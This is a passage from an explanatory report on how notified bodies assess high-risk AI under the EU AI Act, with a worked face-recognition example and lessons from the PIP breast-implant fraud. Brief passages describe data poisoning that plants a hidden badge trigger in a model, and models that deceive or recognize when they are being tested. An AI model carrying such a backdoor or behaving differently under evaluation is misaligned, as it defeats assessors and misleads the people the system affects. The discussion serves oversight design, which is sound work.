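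The Omnibus is less clear about how long bodies with product-law designations may assess AI in those products without an AI Act designation. The preamble describes a power to assess "for 18 months from 27 July 2026", which ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. The article requires the body to apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028 but sets no end date for the power. If a body applied on time and was still waiting for a decision in March 2028, it would have to stop assessing AI according to the preamble, but the article seems to let it continue. The article carries more legal weight, since a preamble can help interpret a law but can't override it. Still, a manufacturer that needs a certificate that spring would be wise to ask its notified body about this early.

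The new **list of codes** has 22 entries:

| Group | Number of codes | What they identify |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | 11 | The product law that covers the AI system |
| AIB | 3 | The biometric use: remote identification, categorization or emotion recognition |
| AIH | 8 | The underlying technology |

The Dutch applicant would need one AIB code and one AIH code. Separating use from technology is a good idea because it prevents experience with one kind of system from qualifying a firm to assess every other kind. The Commission can add, move or remove codes by a delegated act, which is faster than amending the whole law.

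The last code on the list, AIH 0401, shows why that might be necessary. It covers "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". Agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, and many run on general-purpose language models, which are covered by AIH 0301. An authority could therefore decide that an applicant needs only AIH 0301 to assess an agent, or that it needs AIH 0401 as well. The choice matters because grading a chatbot's answers is quite different from checking what an agent did with access to a company's files.

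The list has no code for machinery because the Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Bodies that assess AI in machines will qualify under that regulation. The Dutch accreditor RvA's *Call for interest* asks whether firms want accreditation for safety components that use machine learning and change their own behavior, so RvA was apparently still gauging demand.

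### Accredited, but notified?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of national plans, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) rated the situation clear in 9 member states, partly clear in 12 and unclear in 6. A testing firm in one of those six might not have known where to apply.

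Germany planned to reuse the authorities that already handle each product law. The federal network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Notification* that it expects to deal with AI in radio equipment because it already notifies bodies in that field, though legislators could decide otherwise. This keeps product expertise where it is, but several German offices need someone who understands AI.

Two firms are publicly known to have completed the accreditation step. DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced on 10 March that RvA had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorization. BSI, a British certification company, received a "temporary accreditation" from RvA for the same three uses on 24 March. BSI's accreditation may be temporary because accreditors like to observe applicants at work and there was hardly any AI Act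 work to observe yet, but that is a guess.

DEKRA described itself as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment", and *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that claim. The claim is overstated if DEKRA has only been accredited, because Article 30 also requires a notification and a period for objections. Neither DEKRA's nor BSI's March announcement mentioned a notification. In September 2026, BSI still called itself an "accredited certification body" for biometric AI on its website, though it would probably have called itself a notified body if it were one.

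Bodies that assess medical devices seem to be further behind. Their European association, Team-NB, warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). It later complained, in a comment on the political deal that led to the Omnibus, that lawmakers had let almost two years pass without making national designation procedures possible. It thought these might start in early 2027. Team-NB represents the firms that would have to do the assessments, so it has an interest in longer deadlines, but the slow progress of national authorities supports its complaint.

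Indirect evidence up to September 2026 suggests that few or no bodies have been notified under the AI Act, but a country could have notified one without publicity. Readers can check the exact number in NANDO, along with each body's country and scope. If Team-NB is right about early 2027, medical-device bodies will have about a year and a half to obtain their designations and assess their clients' AI before the rules for products apply.

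## A notified body assesses a face-recognition system

Suppose it is early 2028. The rules for biometric AI have applied since December 2027, and the Dutch testing firm has become a notified body for remote biometric identification. The company that sells face recognition to football stadiums has redesigned its product and wants to put it on the market. The new version still only matches faces and doesn't use a language model. The company first has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.

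### Who has to assess it

The Act contains two procedures for assessing a face-recognition system. Under Annex VI (internal control), the company checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that it developed and monitors the product as the documents describe. No outsider takes part. Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation.

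Article 43 determines which procedure applies. It treats three biometric uses (remote identification, emotion recognition, and sorting people by sensitive characteristics) differently from the other sensitive uses on the Act's list. Remote identification means recognizing people without their active involvement, usually from a distance, by comparing them with a database. Unlocking a phone with a face scan doesn't count, because the phone only confirms one claimed identity.

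A provider of one of these biometric systems may choose between the two procedures if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which the Commission issues as a substitute for them. It must use Annex VII if neither exists, or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the provider must use Annex VII for the restricted part. In this example, no harmonised standard exists yet, so the stadium company needs a notified body and can choose any with the right scope.

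The provider could not choose its notified body if it sold the same software to the police. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body when law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities will use a system. For EU institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor does so. This rule applies only to assessments under Annex VII, so a provider of police software can still choose to assess itself if it has applied the standards.

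Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can allow a system into use for a limited period before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. In urgent cases the police can start using it before they have permission, but if the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

Providers of AI for the other listed uses, such as filtering job applications, grading exams, scoring credit and helping officials decide asylum claims, follow Annex VI. The supply of assessors may explain this difference better than harm alone, since a hiring tool that wrongly rejects people can hurt them at least as much as a camera that gets the wrong football fan stopped. Before the Commission extends Annex VII to any of these uses, it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity and how well internal control works.

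### The company's procedures

The notified body first assesses the company's processes by examining its quality management system. Article 17 requires that system to cover 13 aspects, including how the company tests its software before, during and after development, how it collects and labels data, how it reports serious incidents, and who is responsible for what. If the company's rules require a test on new faces before each release, the assessors can ask for the results from the last three releases. Missing results would suggest that the company doesn't follow its own rule.

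The company must also declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. A body that refuses an application must tell the other notified bodies. The company can still look for a lenient body at the start, but it can't easily hide a refusal and try again elsewhere.

### The documents and the data

The company must also submit its technical documentation. Annex IV requires this to cover the system's purpose, its main design choices, where the training photographs came from, and its accuracy for the groups of people customers will use it on. The company must explain why its accuracy measures suit the system, and include its test logs and "all test reports", dated and signed. Leaving out a bad test run would breach the Act, and the logs should show the omission unless someone has deleted them too.

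Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the notified body must accept. The body can still ask for further evidence if something in the form is unclear.

Where relevant, the body gets full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly remotely, as far as its task requires. The assessors should check whether the same people appear in both the training and the test photographs. A system trained on 30 pictures of one volunteer will probably recognize that volunteer in the test, which makes its error rates look too low. The assessors should also check where the photographs came from, because a system trained on well-lit portraits may do badly with faces filmed from above in the rain. If the company trained and tested the system on data that reflect the setting where customers will use it, the Act presumes that the system meets the corresponding data requirement.

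Checking accuracy by ethnic group is legally difficult because it requires labels that reveal people's ethnic origin, which EU law treats as especially sensitive data. Article 4a, which the *Digital Omnibus on AI* added to the Act, lets providers use such data to look for bias if they can't do so with other data. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, one condition is that no other party gets access to the data. Yet the assessors need the labels to recalculate the company's figures, and Annex VII gives them access to test data. The Act doesn't explain how to reconcile these rules. A provider can probably avoid the problem by testing on volunteers who agree to share their data with the notified body.

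### Further tests and access to the model

The notified body can base the certificate on the company's tests, without running the system itself, if those tests satisfy it. If it has doubts, it can demand more evidence or more tests from the company. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

So the amount of independent testing depends largely on how easily the body is satisfied. A team that has never tested face recognition may not notice that a company used only daytime footage, and would then see no reason to run its own tests. Because the Act relies on the assessors to recognize a weak test, Article 31's vagueness about testing skill is a more serious problem.

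The notified body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to judge conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

For face recognition, this restriction usually does little harm, since an assessor can run the system and count its errors. Hidden tampering is harder to detect this way. Someone could slip altered photographs into the training data so that the system ignores anyone who wears a particular badge, an attack known as data poisoning, which Article 15 specifically mentions. Ordinary tests would miss it unless a volunteer happened to wear the badge. An engineer with access to the parameters could search for such a trigger more efficiently, but might not find it. The body could get that access only after exhausting its other options,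 and it is hard to say when it has done that for a trigger it knows nothing about.

If the company refuses access, Annex VII doesn't provide a way to settle the dispute, but the body can refuse the certificate if it can't establish that the system conforms. The company could appeal, but it couldn't sell the system on the basis of this assessment in the meantime.

### What the test results show

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but doesn't set a maximum error rate. The company must declare the system's accuracy figures, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use.

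All the figures in the following example are invented. The company films 20,000 volunteers as they walk through stadium gates, while the system compares each of them with a list of 500 banned spectators. None of the volunteers is on the list, so every match is false. (Specialists often count false matches per pair of photographs, but counting them per person is simpler here.)

| Group (invented data) | People tested | False matches | False match rate | 95% confidence interval |
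|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 12,000 | 6 | 0.05% | 0.02% to 0.11% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 5,000 | 5 | 0.10% | 0.03% to 0.23% |
| Darker-skinned men | 2,000 | 6 | 0.30% | 0.11% to 0.65% |
| Darker-skinned women | 1,000 | 5 | 0.50% | 0.16% to 1.2% |
| Everyone | 20,000 | 22 | 0.11% | 0.07% to 0.17% |

The false match rate for darker-skinned women is ten times that for lighter-skinned men. The samples are small, but the two intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the volunteers are a fair sample of each group. The data don't show whether the system does worse with darker-skinned women than with darker-skinned men, because those intervals overlap a lot. The notified body could ask the company to test another 4,000 darker-skinned women. If the rate stayed at 0.5%, the interval for that group would narrow to about 0.3% to 0.7%.

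The overall false-match rate of 0.11% depends on who took part. Lighter-skinned men made up 60% of the volunteers. In a crowd of 40,000 with the same mix, the system would produce about 44 false matches. The same software would produce about 95 if the four groups were equally large. A stadium owner who sees only the overall rate could therefore seriously underestimate how many visitors the system will wrongly flag.

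Annex IV requires the company to report accuracy by group in its technical documentation, which the notified body sees. The stadium owner's instructions need to include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". With a tenfold difference between groups, it would be hard to justify leaving this out.

The body must also check how many banned spectators the system misses. In another invented test, 200 volunteers whose photographs are on the list walk through the gates, and the system misses 20 of them, or 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%. The company could reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance before the system reports a match, but the system would then miss more banned spectators. A false match rate therefore means little without the miss rate at the same setting.

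Whether these error rates are "appropriate" depends on what happens after a match. Suppose ten banned spectators try to enter and the system catches nine. With the 44 false matches, that makes 53 alerts, of which about one in six is correct. Article 14 forbids the stadium to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If the guards compare the photographs carefully, most of the people wrongly flagged will hardly be delayed, but if they simply trust the system, 44 innocent people could be turned away. The notified body should therefore consider how the system presents a match to the guards, and whether the instructions warn them that most alerts are wrong.

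To test robustness, the company could repeat the test at night in the rain. Suppose the system now misses 70 of the 200 people on the list, or 35%. The body could refuse the certificate, ask the company to improve the system, or set conditions on the certificate's validity, such as a minimum level of lighting at the gates. Whatever the body decides, the instructions must mention known circumstances that affect accuracy, so the company would have to disclose the problem with rain and darkness.

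The body could test security in a similar way, for instance by having volunteers wear printed masks or patterned glasses designed to confuse the software. If these tricks rarely worked, that would be useful evidence of security, but an attacker might know a better one.

### What the certificate can claim

The body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate" only if the system itself, not just its documentation, meets the requirements. At most, the evidence supports a claim about a measured property for a stated purpose. In the example, the claim would be roughly that this version, used at well-lit gates with guards and a list of up to 500 people, wrongly matched 22 of 20,000 volunteers and missed 20 of 200 people on the list, and that the notified body considers this performance appropriate for finding banned spectators.

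This claim doesn't cover the same software in a shopping center, where people walk in from all directions and there may be nobody to check a match. It also doesn't cover the same stadium with a list of 5,000, because every visitor would be compared with ten times as many faces and false matches would rise to roughly 440 per game. The certificate also doesn't show that the system treats all groups equally, since the test found that it treats them unequally.

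The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and applies the CE marking, which must include the notified body's identification number so that customers can tell an outside body took part. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that it complies with EU data protection law. The notified body's certificate covers only the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, so using a certified system at a particular stadium may still be illegal.

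The company must put the instructions for use in the EU database along with the certificate, so football fans could look up the declared accuracy. Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control don't have to submit their instructions.

### Expiry and changes

A certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years. The notified body can extend it by up to four years at a time, but only after a new assessment. For AI in products covered by other EU laws, the limit is five years. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets.

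The body periodically audits the company during these years to check that it still follows its quality procedures, and can test the system again. The Act doesn't specify how often the audits must happen. An assessor can use the system's logs to estimate how often its reported matches are wrong, because the logs must include the images that led to a match and the names of the people who verified the result. The logs are less useful for finding banned spectators the system missed, because the Act doesn't require it to keep images that produced no match.

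The company must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect whether the system meets the requirements, or that alters its intended purpose. If the company retrains the system on more photographs of darker-skinned women, for instance, the error rates for every group may change. The body then either assesses the change and adds a supplement to the certificate, or requires a new conformity assessment.

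A new assessment is necessary after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the face-matching software with a general-purpose language model would very likely qualify, but changing the color of the guard's screen would not, unless it made alerts harder to read. The company first decides whether a change could matter enough to report, so the body may not learn about an update the company wrongly left unreported until the next audit.

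When a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the resulting changes don't count as substantial modifications if the company planned for them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A company might specify that the system adjusts its matching threshold at each gate within fixed limits, and the notified body can then test performance at both ends of that range. If the company instead asks to let the system learn freely from each crowd, the body can't know what it is approving and should ask for narrower limits.

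### Might notified bodies never be needed?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, concluded that notified bodies set up specifically under the Act might never be required, although the draft covered them at length. Under the draft, only biometric systems needed these bodies, and even for those, providers would be able to assess themselves once harmonised standards or common specifications existed. The Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025 and hoped to have them before the Act applied.

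The central part of this argument still holds. Article 43 lets biometric providers that have applied the standards choose internal control, and the Omnibus changed only the paragraph about AI in products. The scholars were writing about a draft that initially covered only remote identification. The final list also includes emotion recognition and biometric categorization, but providers of all three have the same option.

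They could not foresee how late the standards would be. If none is available when the biometric rules start to apply, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications, providers will need notified bodies after all. However, the Omnibus's postponement gives the standards organizations more time to finish the documents that would make these assessments optional.

The transitional rules reduce demand further. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A stadium company that made its first sale in November 2027 could avoid a notified body for years. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change the design.

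The argument is weaker for AI in regulated products. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected bodies under the product laws to assess AI in products such as medical devices. Those bodies must now seek designation under the AI Act too, so notified bodies under the Act will probably have work even if every biometric provider self-assesses. Some biometric providers may also want an outside certificate because their customers ask for one.

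The scholars were right that the law may not require any biometric provider to use a notified body in the long run, but the bodies will probably still have some work. The choice of procedure matters most for questions the Act leaves open, such as whether a false match rate of 0.5% for one group is acceptable. Under Annex VII, an outside assessor has to answer that question for a particular system, while under Annex VI the provider answers it, with the help of whatever the standard requires. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that the people a system affects have little experience of standards committees and may struggle to take part in them. If the committee sets no limit for individual groups, a provider using Annex VI will decide whether its own error rates are good enough.

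## The PIP breast implants and the stricter rules that followed

Nobody can yet tell how well notified bodies will work under the AI Act, but they have assessed medical devices under EU law since the 1990s. Their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP told its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, that it used a medical silicone gel, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel that it mixed from industrial ingredients. TÜV audited PIP for more than twelve years without discovering this.

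More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). Some of these implants contained the approved gel, but PIP's records were so poor that each implant must be analyzed to know which gel it contains. PIP's own gel irritated tissue in laboratory tests on rabbits. France's cancer institute found no evidence that women with PIP implants had a higher risk of breast cancer or a rare lymphoma than women with other brands. In December 2011, French ministers nevertheless asked surgeons to offer removal even to women without symptoms.

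### What TÜV examined

TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and handling complaints. The French health products safety agency, AFSSAPS, lists the visits in its *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012). After a preliminary visit in 1996, TÜV carried out twelve audits between July 1997 and January 2010, and concluded each time that the quality system complied. The last audit took three days and ended seven weeks before French inspectors arrived and discovered the fraud.

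After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class for devices in 2003, TÜV also reviewed the implants' design file. The file named a gel from the supplier NuSil. A reviewer could confirm from the file that this gel was suitable for implants, but not that PIP was using it.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who later sued TÜV in Germany, claimed that it made only eight visits from 1998 to 2008 and announced all of them in advance. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary, *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, she also claimed that TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone inspect the implants. The AFSSAPS list shows nine audits in those years, so her count may be slightly off.

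An auditor can detect this kind of fraud from business records with simple arithmetic. Suppose a company ships 10,000 implants in a year, each with 300 grams of gel. It must have used three tonnes of gel, so if its invoices and stock records account for only half a tonne of the approved kind, it filled most of the implants with something else. The auditor doesn't need a laboratory, but does need to see the invoices and be confident that they are genuine.

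### How the fraud came to light

AFSSAPS missed the fraud too. When it inspected PIP in June 2001, it found a batch with the two components in a ratio of 2.7 to 1. PIP attributed this to a weighing error, and the agency accepted PIP's corrections. AFSSAPS also asked PIP to send five implants, and the agency's laboratory found only the approved gel in them, but PIP could have picked good ones to send.

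The agency didn't inspect PIP again until 2010. Until then it relied on TÜV's audits and on doctors' reports of problems. But TÜV did not forward its annual reports, according to AFSSAPS's *Situation Update of the Controls Regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse Company* (2012), and EU law didn't require it to. The US regulator had inspected PIP in May 2000 and sent a warning letter about its manufacturing practices, but the French authorities didn't know this at the time.

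By the end of 2009, doctors had reported ruptures in about 0.11% of the PIP silicone implants sold in France, a rate similar to those of other brands. Including the ruptures that PIP itself had reported, the rate was about 0.61%. AFSSAPS left PIP's own reports out of its comparison because most other manufacturers didn't report ruptures. This was a reasonable way to compare brands, but it also removed a possible warning sign.

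A surgeon wrote to AFSSAPS in November 2008 about the quality of implants and got no answer until March 2010. In November 2009, an expert who advised the agency passed on a tip-off with photographs of raw-material containers that did not come from NuSil. One label had PIP's name on it. The agency asked PIP where it got its materials, and the company's documents mentioned only NuSil gel.

An inspector and a device specialist finally visited on 16 March 2010. The agency had given PIP five days' notice because, despite the photographs, its inspection department didn't yet suspect fraud. The day before the visit, the inspector received another photograph, of containers of an industrial silicone. The two discovered the fraud on their second day at the factory. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, then said that the company had always used its own gel in its smooth and textured implants.

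AFSSAPS later wrote that, given how elaborate the fraud was, there was no obvious reason to think even a surprise inspection would have worked earlier. The agency was reviewing its own record, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But its inspectors succeeded in 2010 without surprise, probably because a photograph had shown them what to look for. For an assessor, a reliable way to receive tip-offs may be as useful as the right to arrive unannounced.

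### What the courts required of TÜV

By the time Schmitt had her implants removed in 2012, PIP was insolvent. According to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, she claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that its auditors would have discovered the wrong silicone if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

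In 2017, in *Schmitt* (case C-219/15), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, a notified body had to take "all steps necessary" to meet its obligations. That wording comes from another barristers' summary, Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017), which calls this a duty to be alert.

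So a notified body could visit a factory for years without opening a single implant, as long as it acted diligently and had no reason for suspicion. This rule is weak because a body that never checks invoices or products is less likely to find evidence that would oblige it to check them. In the PIP case, the photographs went to AFSSAPS rather than TÜV.

The ruling settled what the directive meant, but the German courts still had to decide Schmitt's claim. In France, six distributors and 1,700 women sued TÜV for negligence. The distributors alone sought €28 million, according to Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013). TÜV lost at first, but an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015. France's Court of Cassation ordered a retrial in October 2018, as Hielard and Taix (2018) reported.

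### Rules for particular jobs

The EU had started to revise its device rules in 2008, before the PIP scandal, which made the weakness of notified bodies hard to ignore. The European Commission first issued a recommendation with benchmarks for assessments and unannounced audits, because notified bodies interpreted the existing rules differently. The EU then adopted the binding Medical Device Regulation in April 2017.

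Annex VII of that regulation sets conditions for particular jobs within a notified body, while Article 31 of the AI Act mostly describes the staff as a whole.

| Job | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the product's technical file | A relevant degree or equivalent; four years' work with healthcare products or in a related activity, including two in the design, manufacture, testing or use of the device or technology | "Experience and knowledge" of the relevant types of AI, with no minimum |
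| Auditing the manufacturer's quality system | A relevant degree or equivalent; four years' work of the same general kind, including two in quality management | No separate condition |
| Making the final decision on a certificate | Must be an employee of the notified body, not an outside expert | No separate condition, though the body needs "sufficient internal competences" to evaluate outsiders' work |

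Years of work are easy to verify but are only a rough guide to skill. The two engineers who wanted to assess a language model for stadium guards had taken a short course and done one earlier project. If the AI Act had a rule like the one for device reviewers, the authority could probably reject them after reading their résumés. It would also have to reject someone who had spent 18 months finding serious faults in language models but had no other relevant experience.

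These conditions alone might not have exposed PIP. A reviewer with twenty years' experience of silicone could have approved the same design file, because it described a suitable gel. Experience would have helped if it had led someone to ask how much gel PIP was buying, or to cut open an implant.

The rules on unannounced audits deal with that problem more directly. Under Annex IX, a notified body must audit a manufacturer's quality system at least once a year and visit without warning at least once every five years. During that visit, it must test a sample of the devices, or one taken from the production process, to check that it matches the technical documentation. This reverses the part of *Schmitt* that excused notified bodies from looking at the product. A fraud could still go on for nearly five years between surprise visits, unless an ordinary audit or a tip-off exposed it. The AI Act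 doesn't require any unannounced visits.

The device rules also bring in outsiders when a country designates a notified body. The national authority and a team of experts chosen by the Commission assess the applicant together, including at its premises, and a joint team returns for later reassessments. Foreign experts who interview an applicant's staff are much more likely to notice that none of them can do the work than authorities that see only the file, as happens under the AI Act.

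### What strictness costs in capacity

Stricter rules are of limited use to patients if manufacturers can't get their devices assessed. The Commission paid for regular surveys of the notified bodies to monitor whether they could, and the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) presents the twentieth. By the end of February 2026, there were 53 bodies for medical devices and diagnostic tests, up from 39 in the first survey in spring 2023.

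Certificates still take a long time to issue. Among bodies that had issued certificates for both a quality system and a product, about half said the work usually took 13 to 18 months after signing the contract. Another 31% said 19 to 24 months, and 10% said more than two years. A manufacturer may also wait weeks or months for the contract.

Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies for medical devices said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. Lack of resources made up only about 6% of the reasons bodies gave for refusing applications. The most common reasons were a device outside the body's permitted scope and an incomplete application. The refusal figures may understate the shortage of staff, since an overstretched body can accept an application and work on it slowly.

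The survey can't isolate the effect of the staff rules, because the regulation also requires more clinical evidence and more paperwork. A study for the Commission found that more than half of the device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the new rules, as reported in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. Some of the dropped products may have been poor, but patients can also lose good devices that sell in small numbers.

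The EU has responded by limiting the time an assessment may take. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) applies from 25 February 2027 and sets these maximums:

| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the application and signing the contract | 30 days |
| Auditing the quality system | 120 days |
| Checking the product | 90 days |
| Deciding and issuing the certificate | 20 days |

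The audit and the product check usually run in parallel, so the limits add up to 170 days, or less than six months. But the notified body can stop the clock up to four times during each while it waits for answers from the manufacturer. They agree on how long each pause lasts, and the regulation doesn't cap it, so some assessments will still take more than a year.

A body that runs out of time can't refuse a certificate for that reason alone and must continue until it reaches a decision. This protects manufacturers from a rushed refusal but gives less protection against a rushed approval, which is more dangerous for patients. Each body must also publish an annual report on how long its assessments take and what they cost, which will let manufacturers compare bodies by speed and price. The regulation doesn't require the report to include how many faulty products the body found, so patients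 won't learn from it which bodies are thorough.

The regulation also makes renewals lighter. To renew a product certificate, the notified body looks mainly at the manufacturer's list of changes, recent safety reports, and updates to the risk analysis and clinical evidence. This saves a lot of repeated work when the manufacturer is honest, but a manufacturer that has secretly replaced its gel won't list the change. Unannounced audits are therefore more important under the new system. The regulation keeps them and requires price quotations to include their typical cost.

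Requiring four years' relevant experience would probably reduce capacity even more under the AI Act, because the device sector already had many experienced notified bodies when its rules became stricter. But the device figures suggest that some of the best safeguards take little of experts' time. A surprise visit every five years takes a small fraction of the effort of a full assessment, and comparing invoices with output requires accounting skill rather than scarce technical knowledge.

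### From silicone to software

The PIP case shows that an auditor can find a quality system in good order even when the product does not match its documentation. A company that sells AI could commit a similar fraud by submitting one model for assessment and selling another. This would be easier to detect in one respect, because exact copies of a model have identical parameters, while PIP's gel varied so much between batches that testing one implant revealed little about the next. An assessor can compare the checksum of the assessed model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with that of the file on the company's servers. The assessor would still have to check that customers' questions go to the model on those servers.

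Laboratories could identify PIP's gel because they had samples of the approved gel, made by NuSil, to compare it with. They used chromatography, which separates the molecules in a mixture, and found that PIP's gels had a different pattern from NuSil's. Other tests were less revealing. According to AFSSAPS, the textured implants failed a test of how far the shell stretches before it breaks, but both smooth and textured implants passed a fatigue test. A notified body that tested only for fatigue could have approved both types based on genuine test results.

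It was much harder to establish what the gel would do inside the body. The tests for genetic damage gave negative or unclear results, and the batches varied too much for toxicologists to draw conclusions about all the implants. But they at least had established tests for irritation and genetic damage, and standards for judging some of the results.

The comparison with AI fails when the question is how a model tends to behave. A checksum can prove that a company is selling the model it submitted, but if that model tends to deceive people, so will every exact copy. Assessors have no reference sample of an honest model to compare it with, and no agreed test comparable to chromatography that would reveal the difference. An unannounced visit can keep a company from preparing for the assessors, but the model may still recognize that it is being tested.

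## What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of those who certify AI management systems

TÜV's audits at PIP examined the company's quality system, not the implants. Firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 similarly examine how a company manages its AI work. ISO (2025) published the rules for these certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025.

ISO/IEC 42006 has only 31 pages because it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard that sets general rules for certifying any management system, such as one for quality or information security. Many clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 just refer back to the older standard. BSI, which publishes British standards and also certifies companies, gave auditors' experience and the calculation of audit time as examples of what the general rules lacked.

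India's accreditation board for certifiers, NABCB, checks applicants against both standards at once. Its April 2026 checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, sets the clauses side by side, so readers can see which rules are specific to AI.

### What each auditor must have

Clause 7.2.2, which appears in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), requires the certifier to choose auditors who each have:

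- professional education or training at a level equivalent to university
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that included audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit
- experience of at least ten audit days or three management-system audits within the last five years
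- current knowledge of AI systems and auditing, which they keep up through further training and audits

An auditor must have gained audit experience under a more experienced auditor's supervision. That experience must include at least one surveillance audit (a periodic check on a certified company) and one audit for a first certificate or a renewal.

These criteria are far more concrete than those in Article 31 of the AI Act, and an accreditation body can check most of them against a résumé.

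The criterion about AI is the loosest. A year "related to AI systems" could be spent training language models or writing a hospital's policy on buying AI products. It is also unclear whether that year can be one of the four or must be in addition to them. The audit experience doesn't have to involve AI. One of the standard's examples is ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, so ten days of auditing quality management at a furniture factory would count.

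The certifier must also show that its auditors hold "recognized" qualifications specific to AI management systems. The clause doesn't name any qualifications or specify who must recognize them.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 has a rule that comes close to the practical test the AI Act lacks. Before a certifier authorizes an auditor, a competent evaluator must watch them conduct an audit. The evaluator can see whether the auditor asks good follow-up questions and notices a missing record. But because this tests auditing, someone could pass without being able to find a fault in a model.

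### What the team can share

Few people are experts in law, statistics, software and auditing, so the standard lets team members divide some of the required knowledge between them.

| Every auditor needs to know | The team needs to know between them |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and the documents used to certify against it | All the controls listed in ISO/IEC 42001, and how companies put them into practice |
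| General AI concepts and the stages in the life of an AI system | The algorithms, methods and tools of data science and AI, such as machine learning |
| How organizations manage and govern AI | Risk and impact assessment, data quality, bias and, where relevant, information security |
| The terminology, technologies, practices and risks of the client's business sector | Software development, and good practice for trustworthy AI in that sector |
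| The principles of auditing | How to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system |

The team must also know the laws that apply to AI. Each auditor must be able to apply their knowledge of AI, but only the team as a whole needs skill in "the technical aspects of the activity to be audited".

Sharing the required expertise across a team makes it possible to assemble one, but one person may then be the only one who understands machine learning. If that person misreads a test report, the other auditors may not be able to tell.

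The standard also leaves certifiers to define how deep the knowledge must be. One certifier might require a team member to have trained a language model, while another might accept a two-day course. Both could comply if they can justify their criteria to the accreditation body.

A certifier must set further competence criteria for the "technical area" of each audit. It can define that area by type of AI (such as language processing), by use (such as retail), or by both. A certifier that defines the area as "retail" could send a team that knows sales forecasting to audit a company that makes shopping chatbots. The AI Act is stricter here, because a notified body for biometric AI needs separate codes for the use and the technology.

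### Team leaders, technical experts and the final decision

An audit team leader must have taken an active part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, from planning to the final report. The supervisor must be an experienced auditor of AI management systems who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

Very few people can have met that condition in July 2025, so the standard lets certifiers instead count three audits against ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. This allowance lasts up to two years after the year of publication, which seems to mean until the end of 2027.

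Under this allowance, someone can lead an AI audit after practicing only on security audits. The substitution is reasonable in some ways, because security auditors also review risk assessments and check whether a company follows its own controls. These leaders also still need the year of AI-related work and the 24 hours of training. But once they have conducted three AI audits, they can supervise new team leaders, and they can't teach those leaders to question a company's model tests if they haven't learned to do it themselves.

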